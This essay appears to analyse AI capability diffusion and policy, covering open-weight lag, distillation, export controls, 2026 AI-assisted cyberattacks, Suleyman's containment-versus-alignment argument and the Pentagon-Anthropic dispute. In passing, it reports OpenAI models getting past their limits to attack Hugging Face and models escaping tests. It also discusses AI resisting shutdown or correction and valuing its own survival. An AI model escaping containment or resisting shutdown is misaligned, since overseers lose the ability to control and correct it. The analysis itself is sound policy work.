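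In the newest comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of one closed American model within 93 days but trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a general index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Its predecessor, K3, was cheaper than its American rivals, at an average of $0.95 per task compared with $1.06 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. Paying about a third of Fable 5's price may matter more to many buyers, and to criminals, than having the best model.

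### How capabilities get out

The lag sums up several routes by which capabilities spread, and a policy that blocks one of them may leave the others open.

Publishing a model's weights is the fastest way to spread its capabilities, since everyone gets the model at once, but not everyone can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Even at half a byte per weight, it would need about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, far more than a home computer has. People without such hardware can rent it or wait for smaller models. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared frontier models with models that fit on a consumer graphics card and found that the small ones caught up within a year. The real delay could be longer, because small models may do better on standard tests than on unfamiliar work.

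Distillation lets a developer learn from a model it cannot download. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 into six smaller models, training them on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had generated. Distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. In 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's AI, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that K3's test results lend this some support. A model trained this way can learn only from the answers the stronger model gives. If Anthropic's safeguards block most requests for help with hacking, a model trained on Claude's answers might code very well and still be weak at hacking, as K3 was.

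That is suggestive, but Moonshot may simply have worked harder on coding. K3.1 Pro also matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks a few months later, so whatever held K3 back did not last long. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. A company with a closed model can look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, but people who resell access can spread those questions over many accounts.

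There is no useful measurement of stolen weights either. No theft had come to light by the end of 2025, and a spy agency that succeeded would not announce it. The published lags would not reflect a theft, because they only cover models that outsiders can test. A single theft could eliminate the delay for whoever carried it out, because they would have the current model rather than one from five months ago.

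Research spreads through papers, conversations and people who change jobs. OpenAI hid how o1 worked, but knowing that the approach worked may have helped others almost as much as a description would. DeepSeek then published a paper on R1 along with the weights. By August 2025, about seven months later, three more Chinese model families (Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5) had roughly caught up with DeepSeek on the tasks in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, though none had overtaken it. The comparison doesn't show how much their developers learned from the paper and how much from using R1 itself.

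Companies can also buy chips legally, rent them in another country or get them from smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, a range so wide that the true number is largely unknown. Legal sales can be large too. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy and former member of OpenAI's board, discussed reports that the United Arab Emirates would get hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips. Chip companies say that China will supply such customers if America refuses, but Toner agreed with the interviewer that China cannot make those chips.

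Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, give an indirect idea of what export controls have done. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai mostly used between 4 and 6 trillion trillion calculations for each of their open-weight models from mid-2025 to January 2026. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 66 trillion trillion, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. So these Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier with roughly a tenth of GPT-5's training compute.

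The small training runs may not be due to a shortage of chips, since OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, used about as little compute. Developers may keep open models small so that more people can run them. The controls probably do limit Chinese developers, and the lag might be shorter without them, but it is unclear by how much. Toner told Wiblin, the interviewer, that there had been very little agreement on what the controls were for, which makes it even harder to judge whether they work.

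### What a fixed capability costs after three years

The last route is the falling cost of training. If training a model with a certain dangerous ability costs $300 million today, and the cost falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, as it did for GPT-2 by Karpathy's figures, it would cost 300 / 2.5³, or about $19 million, after three years. That is still too expensive for criminals working from home, but hundreds of companies could afford it.

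Results from newer models suggest the cost could fall much faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained with about 33 trillion trillion calculations, scored 142.0 on Epoch AI's index in February 2025. Three months later, an updated R1 scored 142.2 with about 4 trillion trillion, or 8.25 times fewer. If the cost fell by that factor every year, the $300 million model would cost about $530,000 after three years ($300 million / 8.25³), which a small start-up or a well-funded terrorist group could afford.

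The second figure is less reliable than the first. It comes from two companies at nearly the same time. Much of the difference may therefore reflect how efficiently each company worked, and a single pair cannot establish a yearly rate. R1's developers may also have saved money by learning from other companies' models. Both sums leave out staff, data and failed attempts, which a newcomer would have to pay for.

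Anyone who can download a model of the same ability, on the other hand, avoids the training cost altogether.

### Three policy answers

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published a plan that treats advanced AI rather like nuclear weapons. It has three parts. States would deter each other from seeking a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that aimed for one. The three men call this mutual assured AI malfunction. States would also compete to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, and they would keep the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

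For this last part, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose three kinds of security:

- For chips, governments would know where the most advanced ones are, by tracking shipments and inventories and perhaps by building location checks into the hardware.
- For information, they would protect the weights of the most capable models from theft.
- For the AI systems themselves, companies would have incentives to detect and block malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order check for known pathogens.

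The reasoning is that even a superpower cannot deter a group that doesn't care about retaliation, so somebody has to deny it the means. The plan is more realistic than a treaty to stop AI development because it relies on rival states' shared interest in disarming terrorists rather than on trust between them. However, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and securing American weights does not stop anyone from downloading a model that Moonshot gives away. The plan would need China's government to conclude that publishing such models endangers China too.

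In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades because people and organisations adopted them slowly. They expect AI to spread slowly too, however fast the models improve. If they are right, societies have time to adapt, and drastic measures to prevent a sudden catastrophe would do more harm than good.

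Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model is the right place to stop misuse. A request for a persuasive email usually doesn't show whether the sender wants to sell shoes or steal passwords. The email provider has far more information, including who sent the message, how many people received it and where the links lead. They would therefore put most defences downstream of the model, in email filters, browsers, software updates, laboratories and banks.

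Their general term for this is resilience, which means acting in advance to limit the damage when harm occurs. It includes ordinary security work, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and support for defenders who use AI. They argue that nonproliferation makes a society less resilient because it leaves everyone relying on a few models, so a single flaw could affect them all, and keeps good tools from smaller defenders. It would also be hard to enforce without intrusive powers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even nuclear nonproliferation required inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

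*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had also called for more work on adaptation, but as a complement to changing or restricting the models. Resilience and control can therefore be pursued together.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees with much of the case for control. She accepts that AI may soon help people attack power grids or make new pathogens, that some people will try, that society is not ready, and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions. She rejects only the conclusion that long-term nonproliferation is the answer.

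Her argument depends on distinguishing two targets for policy. One is the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time. These keep getting more expensive to build, so governments can keep track of the few organisations that build them. The other is a fixed capability, such as helping a beginner to engineer smallpox. That capability may need a huge data centre at first, but within a couple of years it may run on a gaming laptop. Misuse by terrorists belongs to the second category, because smallpox does not become less dangerous when better models appear.

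Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by monitoring a few enrichment plants, but eventually anyone with enough land would be a suspect, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

She would use the adaptation buffer, the time before a capability spreads, to prepare for it. For cyberattacks, that could mean helping the operators of power stations improve their security, building defensive tools with the best models and planning for recovery. For biology, it could mean screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She presents these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

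Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open versions of new capabilities for a while, which Toner supports, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that preparation starts before they exist. Toner admits the buffer may still be too short, because progress could be very fast, several threats could arrive together, or somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also says her argument does not cover the danger that AI systems escape human control, where there may be no second chance to adapt.

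The three positions overlap in practice, since all of them have room for DNA screening and better security. Toner is even open to chip controls and weight security as parts of a broader strategy, though she thinks chip controls are much more realistic for limiting who can build a frontier model than for keeping a few chips away from a terrorist. She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two and would agree with her if they said so.

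The main dispute with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is about how long a capability can be kept from terrorists. Spending heavily on enforcement makes sense if it can keep the capability from them indefinitely. But if enforcement can only delay them, it competes for money with vaccines and secure software, and the delay helps only if someone uses the time to build these defenses.

Toner and the Princeton authors also disagree about whether the delay is worth having. She values it because she takes the worst attacks seriously and expects them soon. They expect slower change and worry more that restrictions will harm defenders and competition. In biology, wrongly dismissing her view would do more harm than wrongly dismissing theirs. The reverse is true for ordinary software, where there are many defenders and a shared tool helps them all. This is a reason to set policy separately for each capability.

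### Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on December 1, 2026 that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built. If open-weight models match them in four to seven months, people will be able to download a comparable model between April and July 2027.

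Suppose that software makers have fixes ready on the first day, and that each month half of the organisations still at risk install them. About 6% remain exposed after four months, and under 1% after seven. If half of those still at risk install the fixes every three months instead, about 40% remain exposed after four months and 20% after seven.

So whether a given lag is long enough depends on how quickly people can update or replace their devices. Four months is more than enough for a phone that updates itself overnight. But a hospital may need two years to fund and replace a scanner whose maker no longer issues fixes, which is longer than any measured lag. Delay also uses up the time available, so an organisation that waits three months before acting has one to four months left.

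The assumption about fixes is also generous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, before the finished updates reached users. In cases like this the relevant delay is days or weeks, and a buffer of several months does not help people who install updates late.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Defenders had a chance to prepare in 2026. In April, AISI found some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, in GPT-5.5 and in Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected users. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told organisations to prepare for a surge in security fixes, and in June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*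 (2026) reports that by late September software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks.

On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, in several sectors. Attackers were combining software meant for testing an organisation's own security with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Some victims suffered outages, and others lost control of their systems. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. But the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

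The attacks also tended to be easy to notice, but the NCSC has warned that this may change if attackers start to value stealth (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The NCSC gave no count of the attacks, so nobody outside the agency can tell how large the rise was or how many would have happened without AI. Organisations may also have become better at recognising AI in an attack. These were ordinary attacks on common weaknesses, so they reveal little about an engineered virus or the failure of a national power grid.

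The results are discouraging for nonproliferation. Some attackers used models that anyone can download, and others bought access from resellers without the provider's consent. Restrictions on publishing weights would not affect the resellers. To stop them, a provider has to check who its customers are and close suspicious accounts. Criminal markets were selling altered models and AI hacking services by July, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026).

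Many of the open models were not recent. At a hacking conference in November, an analyst from the security company CrowdStrike said that older models with weak safeguards had worked well enough for many attackers. Johnson, who reported the remarks, adds that good software around such a model can make it a powerful tool. Toner has a similar worry, that a new technique might make models already in circulation more dangerous. This is also a problem for measuring the buffer by comparing models as they come out, because a model that seemed fairly harmless at its release can become more dangerous a year later, when nobody can withdraw it.

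Open models were cheap to run as well. In AISI's tests, on hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker using DeepSeek's model can therefore try about 45 targets for the price of one with Claude. At that price, small organisations that attackers used to ignore can no longer count on being left alone.

The NCSC's findings give more support to the resilience camp, since most of the damage could have been prevented without restricting anyone's access. Defenders have also used open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's models in July. But the practices that would have prevented most of the damage had been standard advice for years, and many organisations had not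 followed them. A critic in the same article points out that a hospital, unlike a criminal group, cannot change tactics in a week. An NCSC official also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

An organisation that installs every update at once can break its own systems, which is one reason cautious managers wait. According to Johnson, American policymakers were dealing that November with outages that seemed to come partly from the rush to install so many fixes.

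Toner's account fits these events best. There was a buffer, which the software makers used but many of their customers did not. Governments mostly used the time to warn people. Toner proposed much more, such as money and staff for the operators of essential services, but a few months is very little time to organise that from scratch.

### What delays diffusion, and for how long

Keeping weights closed delays the spread of hacking ability by about four to seven months at current rates, and the spread of general ability by about three to eight months. If the leading companies published their best models immediately, there would be no delay. Part of the delay depends on how quickly competitors can catch up, which closed companies don't control. These figures are averages over recent models, and the delay could be much shorter for the next one.

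Chip controls probably add some delay by limiting the size of training runs in China and the number of copies a user can run. No measurement isolates their effect, so claims that they add a year, or nothing, go beyond the evidence. The controls are better suited to slowing the construction of frontier models than to keeping any one capability rare, because the computing power a given capability requires keeps falling. Protecting weights from theft keeps the existing delay from suddenly disappearing but doesn't add to it. Checks on accounts may slow distillation and illegal resale, though nobody has shown by how much.

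Controls that depend on the cooperation of someone who already has the weights fail almost completely. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but the refusals barely hindered the testers. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none and that each successful attack on the simulated networks cost about $42. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that nobody can monitor a locally run model for signs that someone is planning a chemical or biological attack. Attempts to permanently restrict a fixed capability fail more slowly, as training gets cheaper and the number of people to watch grows.

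The companies and governments that impose a delay do not decide when it ends. Anthropic restricted Mythos and monitored its use, and the American government also had a say in who could have it. But in November 2026 Moonshot, in Beijing, decided to let everyone download a model that hacks about as well as Mythos 5 did in June.

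## November 2025 onwards: Suleyman's call for containment before alignment

On November 6, 2025, Mustafa Suleyman announced that he would lead a new Microsoft team formed to build superintelligence, meaning AI that goes far beyond human performance. In 2023 he had mostly told other people to contain powerful technology, but now his own laboratory's products would need containing. He explained how he meant to build superintelligence and contain it in the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*.

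Suleyman uses "humanist superintelligence" to mean extremely capable AI that stays within limits and works for people. Microsoft would build systems for particular domains, such as medicine, instead of one system designed to beat humans at everything, and would restrict how much they do on their own. In a version of the essay for Project Syndicate, *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), he also wrote that such AI must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

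Suleyman wants every developer to keep AI contained and aligned constantly, and "forever", because a limit that works in March may fail in June if the system has improved itself since. He admits that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee this. He proposes domain-specific systems to make the problem smaller, but claims only that they pose "less severe" challenges, not that they are safe.

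He also accepted that this would mean giving something up. According to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman said that accelerating regardless of the consequences would be a "crazy suicide mission".

### The medical example

Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for diagnosing illness. The New England Journal of Medicine publishes difficult cases as a challenge to its readers, who get a list of symptoms and have to work out what is wrong with the patient. He reports that MAI-DxO solved 85% of them, while human doctors reach about 20% at most and order many more expensive tests. (He also writes that even specialists have pass rates in the low single digits, and does not explain how that fits with the 20%.)

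If the figures are right, AI can be extremely useful in one field without being good at everything. They are very little evidence about safety, because a test of diagnosis does not check whether a system stays within its permissions, accepts being switched off or refuses to help someone poison a patient. The test is also a limited measure of medical skill, because most patients have less obscure diseases than those journals publish as diagnostic puzzles. Some of the published cases may also have been in the system's training data.

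The example does help Suleyman in another way. A diagnostic program only has to read a patient's notes and return text. It does not need to move money, run code on other people's computers or send emails, so Microsoft can deny it those abilities without making it worse at its job. But this would be equally true if the program had scored 50%, because it depends on how little the program has to do.

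The same figures make it harder to see how a doctor would stay in charge. MAI-DxO gets 15% of the cases wrong. Suppose the doctor checking it can solve 20% of cases alone, including 20% of those the system gets wrong. The doctor would then know the correct diagnosis for a fifth of the system's errors, or 3% of all cases. In the other 12%, the system would be wrong and the doctor would have no better answer. The true share is probably higher, since cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for the doctor too. A doctor can sometimes see that a treatment is dangerous without knowing the right diagnosis. But in the trial in Pakistan, flawed advice misled trained doctors on cases far closer to their own ability than these.

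### From who has the system to what it can do

In 2023, Suleyman used "containment" mainly to mean limiting who could get a technology and what they could do with it. His 2025 essay is mainly about containing the AI system itself, which may become smarter than the people who built it.

Suleyman's position changed mostly in emphasis. Axios reported in 2023 that he worried about AI escaping human control, and the proposals in *The Coming Wave* included a reliable off switch. The 2025 essay still mentions "bad actors and the crazy garage tinkerers", but as a further difficulty on top of the main one, whereas they were close to the centre of his argument in 2023.

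Still, the newer meaning of containment changes which objections apply. Microsoft can limit what its own models do on its own servers without a treaty or keeping AI from anyone else, so Howard's complaint that restrictions would leave the public with an inferior service is weaker here. But these limits do nothing about a criminal who has downloaded an obedient open-weight model from somebody else.

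It does not deal with the owner of the system either. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned whether it makes sense to say that anyone can control a superintelligence. He said that anyone who could would be enormously powerful.

### The argument for putting containment first

In January 2026, Suleyman explicitly argued that containment must come before alignment. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote on X, as quoted in *Microsoft AI CEO*, adding that without containment, alignment is "the equivalent of asking nicely". LatestLY's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman warns industry against rushing AI development* covered the argument on January 11. He thought the industry was confusing limits on what AI can do with attempts to make it care about people.

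The slogan isn't literally true, since a driver whose brakes have failed can still steer for a while. The better case for containment first is practical, because a system's access is easier to check than its goals. Developers mostly have to infer a model's goals from its behaviour in tests, and it may behave differently elsewhere. But an engineer can confirm that a system has no network connection, or that it does not have the password to a bank account.

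Developers also need limits most while they are still working on alignment, because they understand the model least then. If they discover a dangerous tendency while the model is in a secure test environment, they can retrain or delete it. After it has copied itself to other computers, they may no longer be able to.

A simple calculation shows how alignment and containment each reduce risk. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having dangerous goals, and a model with such goals has a 10% chance of breaking through its limits. The chance of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Removing the limits raises the risk to 10%, assuming that an unconfined model with dangerous goals always does harm. If a much more capable model could break through 60% of the time, the risk would be 6%, and better alignment would become the more promising way to reduce it. Cutting the chance of dangerous goals from 10% to 1% would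 lower the risk to 0.6%.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but the calculation suggests that putting containment before alignment, as Suleyman proposes, makes sense while people can build limits that the system cannot get round. Containment becomes much less reliable for a system far more capable than its makers, which is the kind he says he is worried about. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face got past their limits, and they were presumably far from superintelligent.

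### Why each needs the other

Some of what people call containment is alignment. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude’s Constitution*, an essay about Anthropic's written principles for its models, discusses corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its creator change its preferences. Corrigibility is hard to achieve because an agent has a reason to resist changes to what it wants. Whether a model accepts correction depends on its preferences, so a developer who relies on that acceptance is relying on alignment, even if the company calls it control in its policy.

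A power switch on the wall, by contrast, works regardless of the system's goals, but only while the system runs in one place, someone notices the problem, and nobody has been persuaded to leave the power on. Each condition is easier to meet if the system isn't working against it.

Containment also weakens whenever people use what the system produces. A sealed system might design a new drug without ever needing internet access, but somebody still has to decide whether to give the drug to patients. Limits and testing may be enough if scientists can test the drug thoroughly by themselves, but if the design is too complicated for them to judge, they are trusting that the system is aligned.

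In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Carlsmith writes of controlling both the motivations and the options of AI systems well enough that people can safely use their work, without saying which should come first. This suggests a more useful rule than "containment first": the less developers know about a model's motivations, the fewer options they should give it. A well-understood model could get more freedom, while a new one with surprising abilities would get very little until developers had tested it.

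Read this way, Suleyman is right about the start of the process, because it is reckless to give a model wide permissions on the assumption that its training worked. He goes too far if he means that developers can finish containment before turning to alignment. In his own essay he wanted both continually, and in the Project Syndicate version he described the goal as AI that is "contained, value-aligned" and focused on human well-being.

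### Whether narrow systems can compete

Suleyman acknowledges a collective action problem, in which less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely. If so, companies that build narrow systems could lose customers to those that don't.

General systems have some advantages over specialised ones. A company can spread the cost of one large model over millions of customers with different needs, while a specialised system has to pay for itself in one market. A general model can also apply what it has learned in one field to another. And a company that wants AI to speed up its research will probably prefer a system that can write code, read papers and plan experiments.

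Narrow systems could still do well where buyers care more about predictability. A hospital, for example, does not need diagnostic software with general abilities, and it may pay extra for a product that regulators can test against a fixed purpose. The two kinds of system may well coexist, but that would not solve Suleyman's problem, because the general ones would still need containing.

A narrow system can still be dangerous, because the risk depends more on what its domain contains than on how small that domain is. A system that is superhuman only at designing viruses would be very specialised and extremely dangerous. Governor Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed California's bill.

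It is also unclear how narrow Microsoft's plans are. Two of the essay's three examples, medicine and clean energy, are specific domains, but the third is an AI companion that would help everyone learn, get things done and feel supported, which covers most of life. MAI-DxO is an "orchestrator", a program that directs other models. If those models are general, only the software around them limits the system to medicine.

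Suleyman announced seven in-house models at Microsoft's Build conference in 2026, according to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* (2026). Several specialise in images, voice or transcription, but the seven also include a coding model and MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model. Suleyman told Fortune in September that someone who can write code can create "all kinds of applications and systems". People can therefore use a coding model for many purposes, even though it specialises in one kind of output.

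### A pledge without an outside judge

In December 2025 Suleyman went further than the essay, promising that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us", as Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reported. He thought everyone should share this view, but called it a fairly novel position in the industry. That month he also told the BBC, according to The National (2025), that anyone who was not a little afraid was not paying attention, and that "fear is healthy and necessary".

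The word "potential" makes the pledge ambiguous. Read strictly, it might require Microsoft to stop already, since models from other companies have escaped their tests, but read loosely, it could let Microsoft continue until a system had almost escaped. Someone has to choose between these readings before the evidence is clear, and for now that is mainly Microsoft. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft consults outside experts and has people attack its models to find weaknesses, but it assesses how severe and how likely a new risk is itself.

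A company can make such judgements honestly and still get them wrong in its own favour. Stopping would waste money it has already spent, and the people who understand the model best have worked on it for years. The pledge would be more credible if an outside evaluator had the right to publish its findings, and it would be binding if a regulator had the power to order a halt.

The pledge also does not bind competitors, so the unilateralist's curse still applies and the least cautious company decides for everyone. The pledge still has some value, though that depends on what others do next. Employees and customers can hold Microsoft to it, and other companies may find it easier to agree to a common rule once one of them has accepted it in public.

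If Suleyman's team abandoned a dangerous project, Microsoft might still sell a similar system built by OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that a new agreement between the companies left Microsoft free to pursue superintelligence and gave it continued early access to OpenAI's best models. A stronger pledge would cover every model Microsoft offers, including those built by other companies.

### Microsoft's interests

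Microsoft is plainly competing, although Suleyman presents humanist superintelligence as an alternative to a race. He told Fortune that the team was working to reach "the absolute frontier" of research, which would take several years and a lot of chips. He ends his essay by describing a new cluster of advanced chips and inviting people to apply for jobs. On another podcast, he put the cost of competing at the frontier at hundreds of billions of dollars over the next decade, according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*.

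Sceptics quoted there doubt that Microsoft can keep its safety promises under this pressure, since it has to justify its spending to shareholders and some rivals have promised less. Suleyman answers that Microsoft has earned its reputation for being careful, and that setting out his vision is part of that discipline. Microsoft's record is some evidence, but it comes from products the company could correct after release, whereas the pledge is about a system nobody could correct. The reaction was mixed even among people who worry about AI. A reader who shared Suleyman's essay on the forum LessWrong expected some to call it safety washing, but thought it was an honest attempt to grapple with the future.

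Some of Microsoft's interests favor safety. Businesses want software that follows instructions and stops when told, so promising control is also good marketing. Microsoft's interests start to conflict with safety when the safer product is much less capable or comes out a year later.

### Rules for the models

On September 14, 2026, Microsoft released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, 2026) that draws on some of these ideas, and invited public comments for six weeks. The 37-page draft aims to keep humans in "meaningful control", according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Microsoft plans to use the final version to guide its models from 2027.

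Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, describes the code's main rules. The models must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and neither customers nor users can override this. They must keep to the scope an operator gives them and may not expand their own goals. They must show their reasoning and must not resist when authorised people correct them or shut them down. Any AI systems they delegate work to must obey the same limits and shutdown instructions.

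This is the fullest account so far of what Suleyman's containment would require, and nearly all of it concerns how a model behaves. A rule that a model must not resist shutdown has no effect until Microsoft either trains a model to follow it, which is itself alignment, or builds a switch that works even if the model resists. The rule on delegation is useful because shutting down one agent achieves little if fifty others continue its work.

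The code has a narrower scope than the 2025 essay. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that the code binds Microsoft's own models but not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts. A business that buys AI through Microsoft therefore needs to check whose model it is getting to know whether the code applies.

### The interviews of autumn 2026

In *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), an interview published the same day as the code, Suleyman said it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate, by which he meant telling "responsible third parties" how capable their models are. He would not say whether Microsoft was joining a safety agreement that other companies were discussing. He listed several obstacles to placing independent evaluators inside companies, including finding a neutral one, deciding what it would do there and settling the details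 with regulators. These difficulties are real, but until someone solves them, Microsoft itself judges whether it has kept its pledge. Asked about an estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, that AI has more than a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, Suleyman called it an unhelpful way to frame the issue.

Suleyman himself used more dramatic language that week. *Mustafa Suleyman warns AI could become 1 silicon species* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he asked for tighter guardrails in a BBC interview and warned that unmanaged AI could evolve into a "silicon species" that competes with humans.

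Suleyman also criticised Anthropic. He shared the company's focus on safety but saw risks in training Claude on ideas about consciousness and its own welfare (Dastin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic’s approach to AI consciousness*). He thought such training could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). In November he added that conscious AI could compete with people for resources (Twin Cities News Talk, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Warns Against Conscious AI Development*).

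The worry is understandable, since a model that has learned to value its own survival may resist being switched off, and users who believe it can suffer may take its side. But any strong goal could give a model a reason to resist, even if it is not conscious and does not talk as if it were, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is switched off. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since AI systems would be harder to sell, alter and delete if they had legal rights.

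More importantly for the January argument, Suleyman was now saying that how a company shapes a model's character can determine whether anyone can contain it. If he is right, developers cannot postpone alignment until containment is in place.

On November 30, Suleyman told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it". In that case, he said, companies should "stop entirely", because the goal is to improve human well-being (The News International, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026).

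The November statement mostly completes Suleyman's position, although taken alone it seems to reverse his order of priorities. In January, he described alignment without containment as merely "asking nicely". By November, he considered a failure of alignment enough reason not to build the system at all, however good the containment. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different decisions. On this reading, developers have to contain a model while they find out whether they can align it, and they should go on to a more powerful one only if they can. This reading also fits the 2025 essay better than the January post does.

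Suleyman's call is still hard to apply, because developers cannot be sure they can align a system until some version of it exists. They would have to build smaller versions, test them under strict limits and decide in advance which results would make them stop. Otherwise each worrying result could become a reason for one more experiment. There may not be much time to work this out. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* that Suleyman predicted in December that models would exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest.

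## Early 2026: the Pentagon, Anthropic and who decides military use

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cut off Anthropic because the company would not drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. The dispute was about those limits, not about how well Claude worked or who had access to it. The day after talks between them collapsed, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and American forces chose targets with a system that reportedly ran Claude.

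### Two limits that existed only on paper

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example. But they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

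Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. After delivering a model, it could not change it, switch it off or read the department's requests. The military version recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic could not see the scores. It would probably have learned that the department had broken the agreement only if somebody told it.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Zvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls this language highly unusual.

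In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave a separate reason for each refusal. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to run them. He had offered to help make them more reliable, but the department had not accepted. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

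The department replied that it wanted to do neither. DW reported that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and the military did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. But Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggests that the two sides may have defined "surveillance" and "autonomous" differently. An official who thinks buying data is not surveillance could sincerely promise to avoid surveillance and still buy data. Anthropic also complained that the department's last draft contained legal wording that would let it disregard the safeguards "at will".

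### The ultimatum and the blacklist

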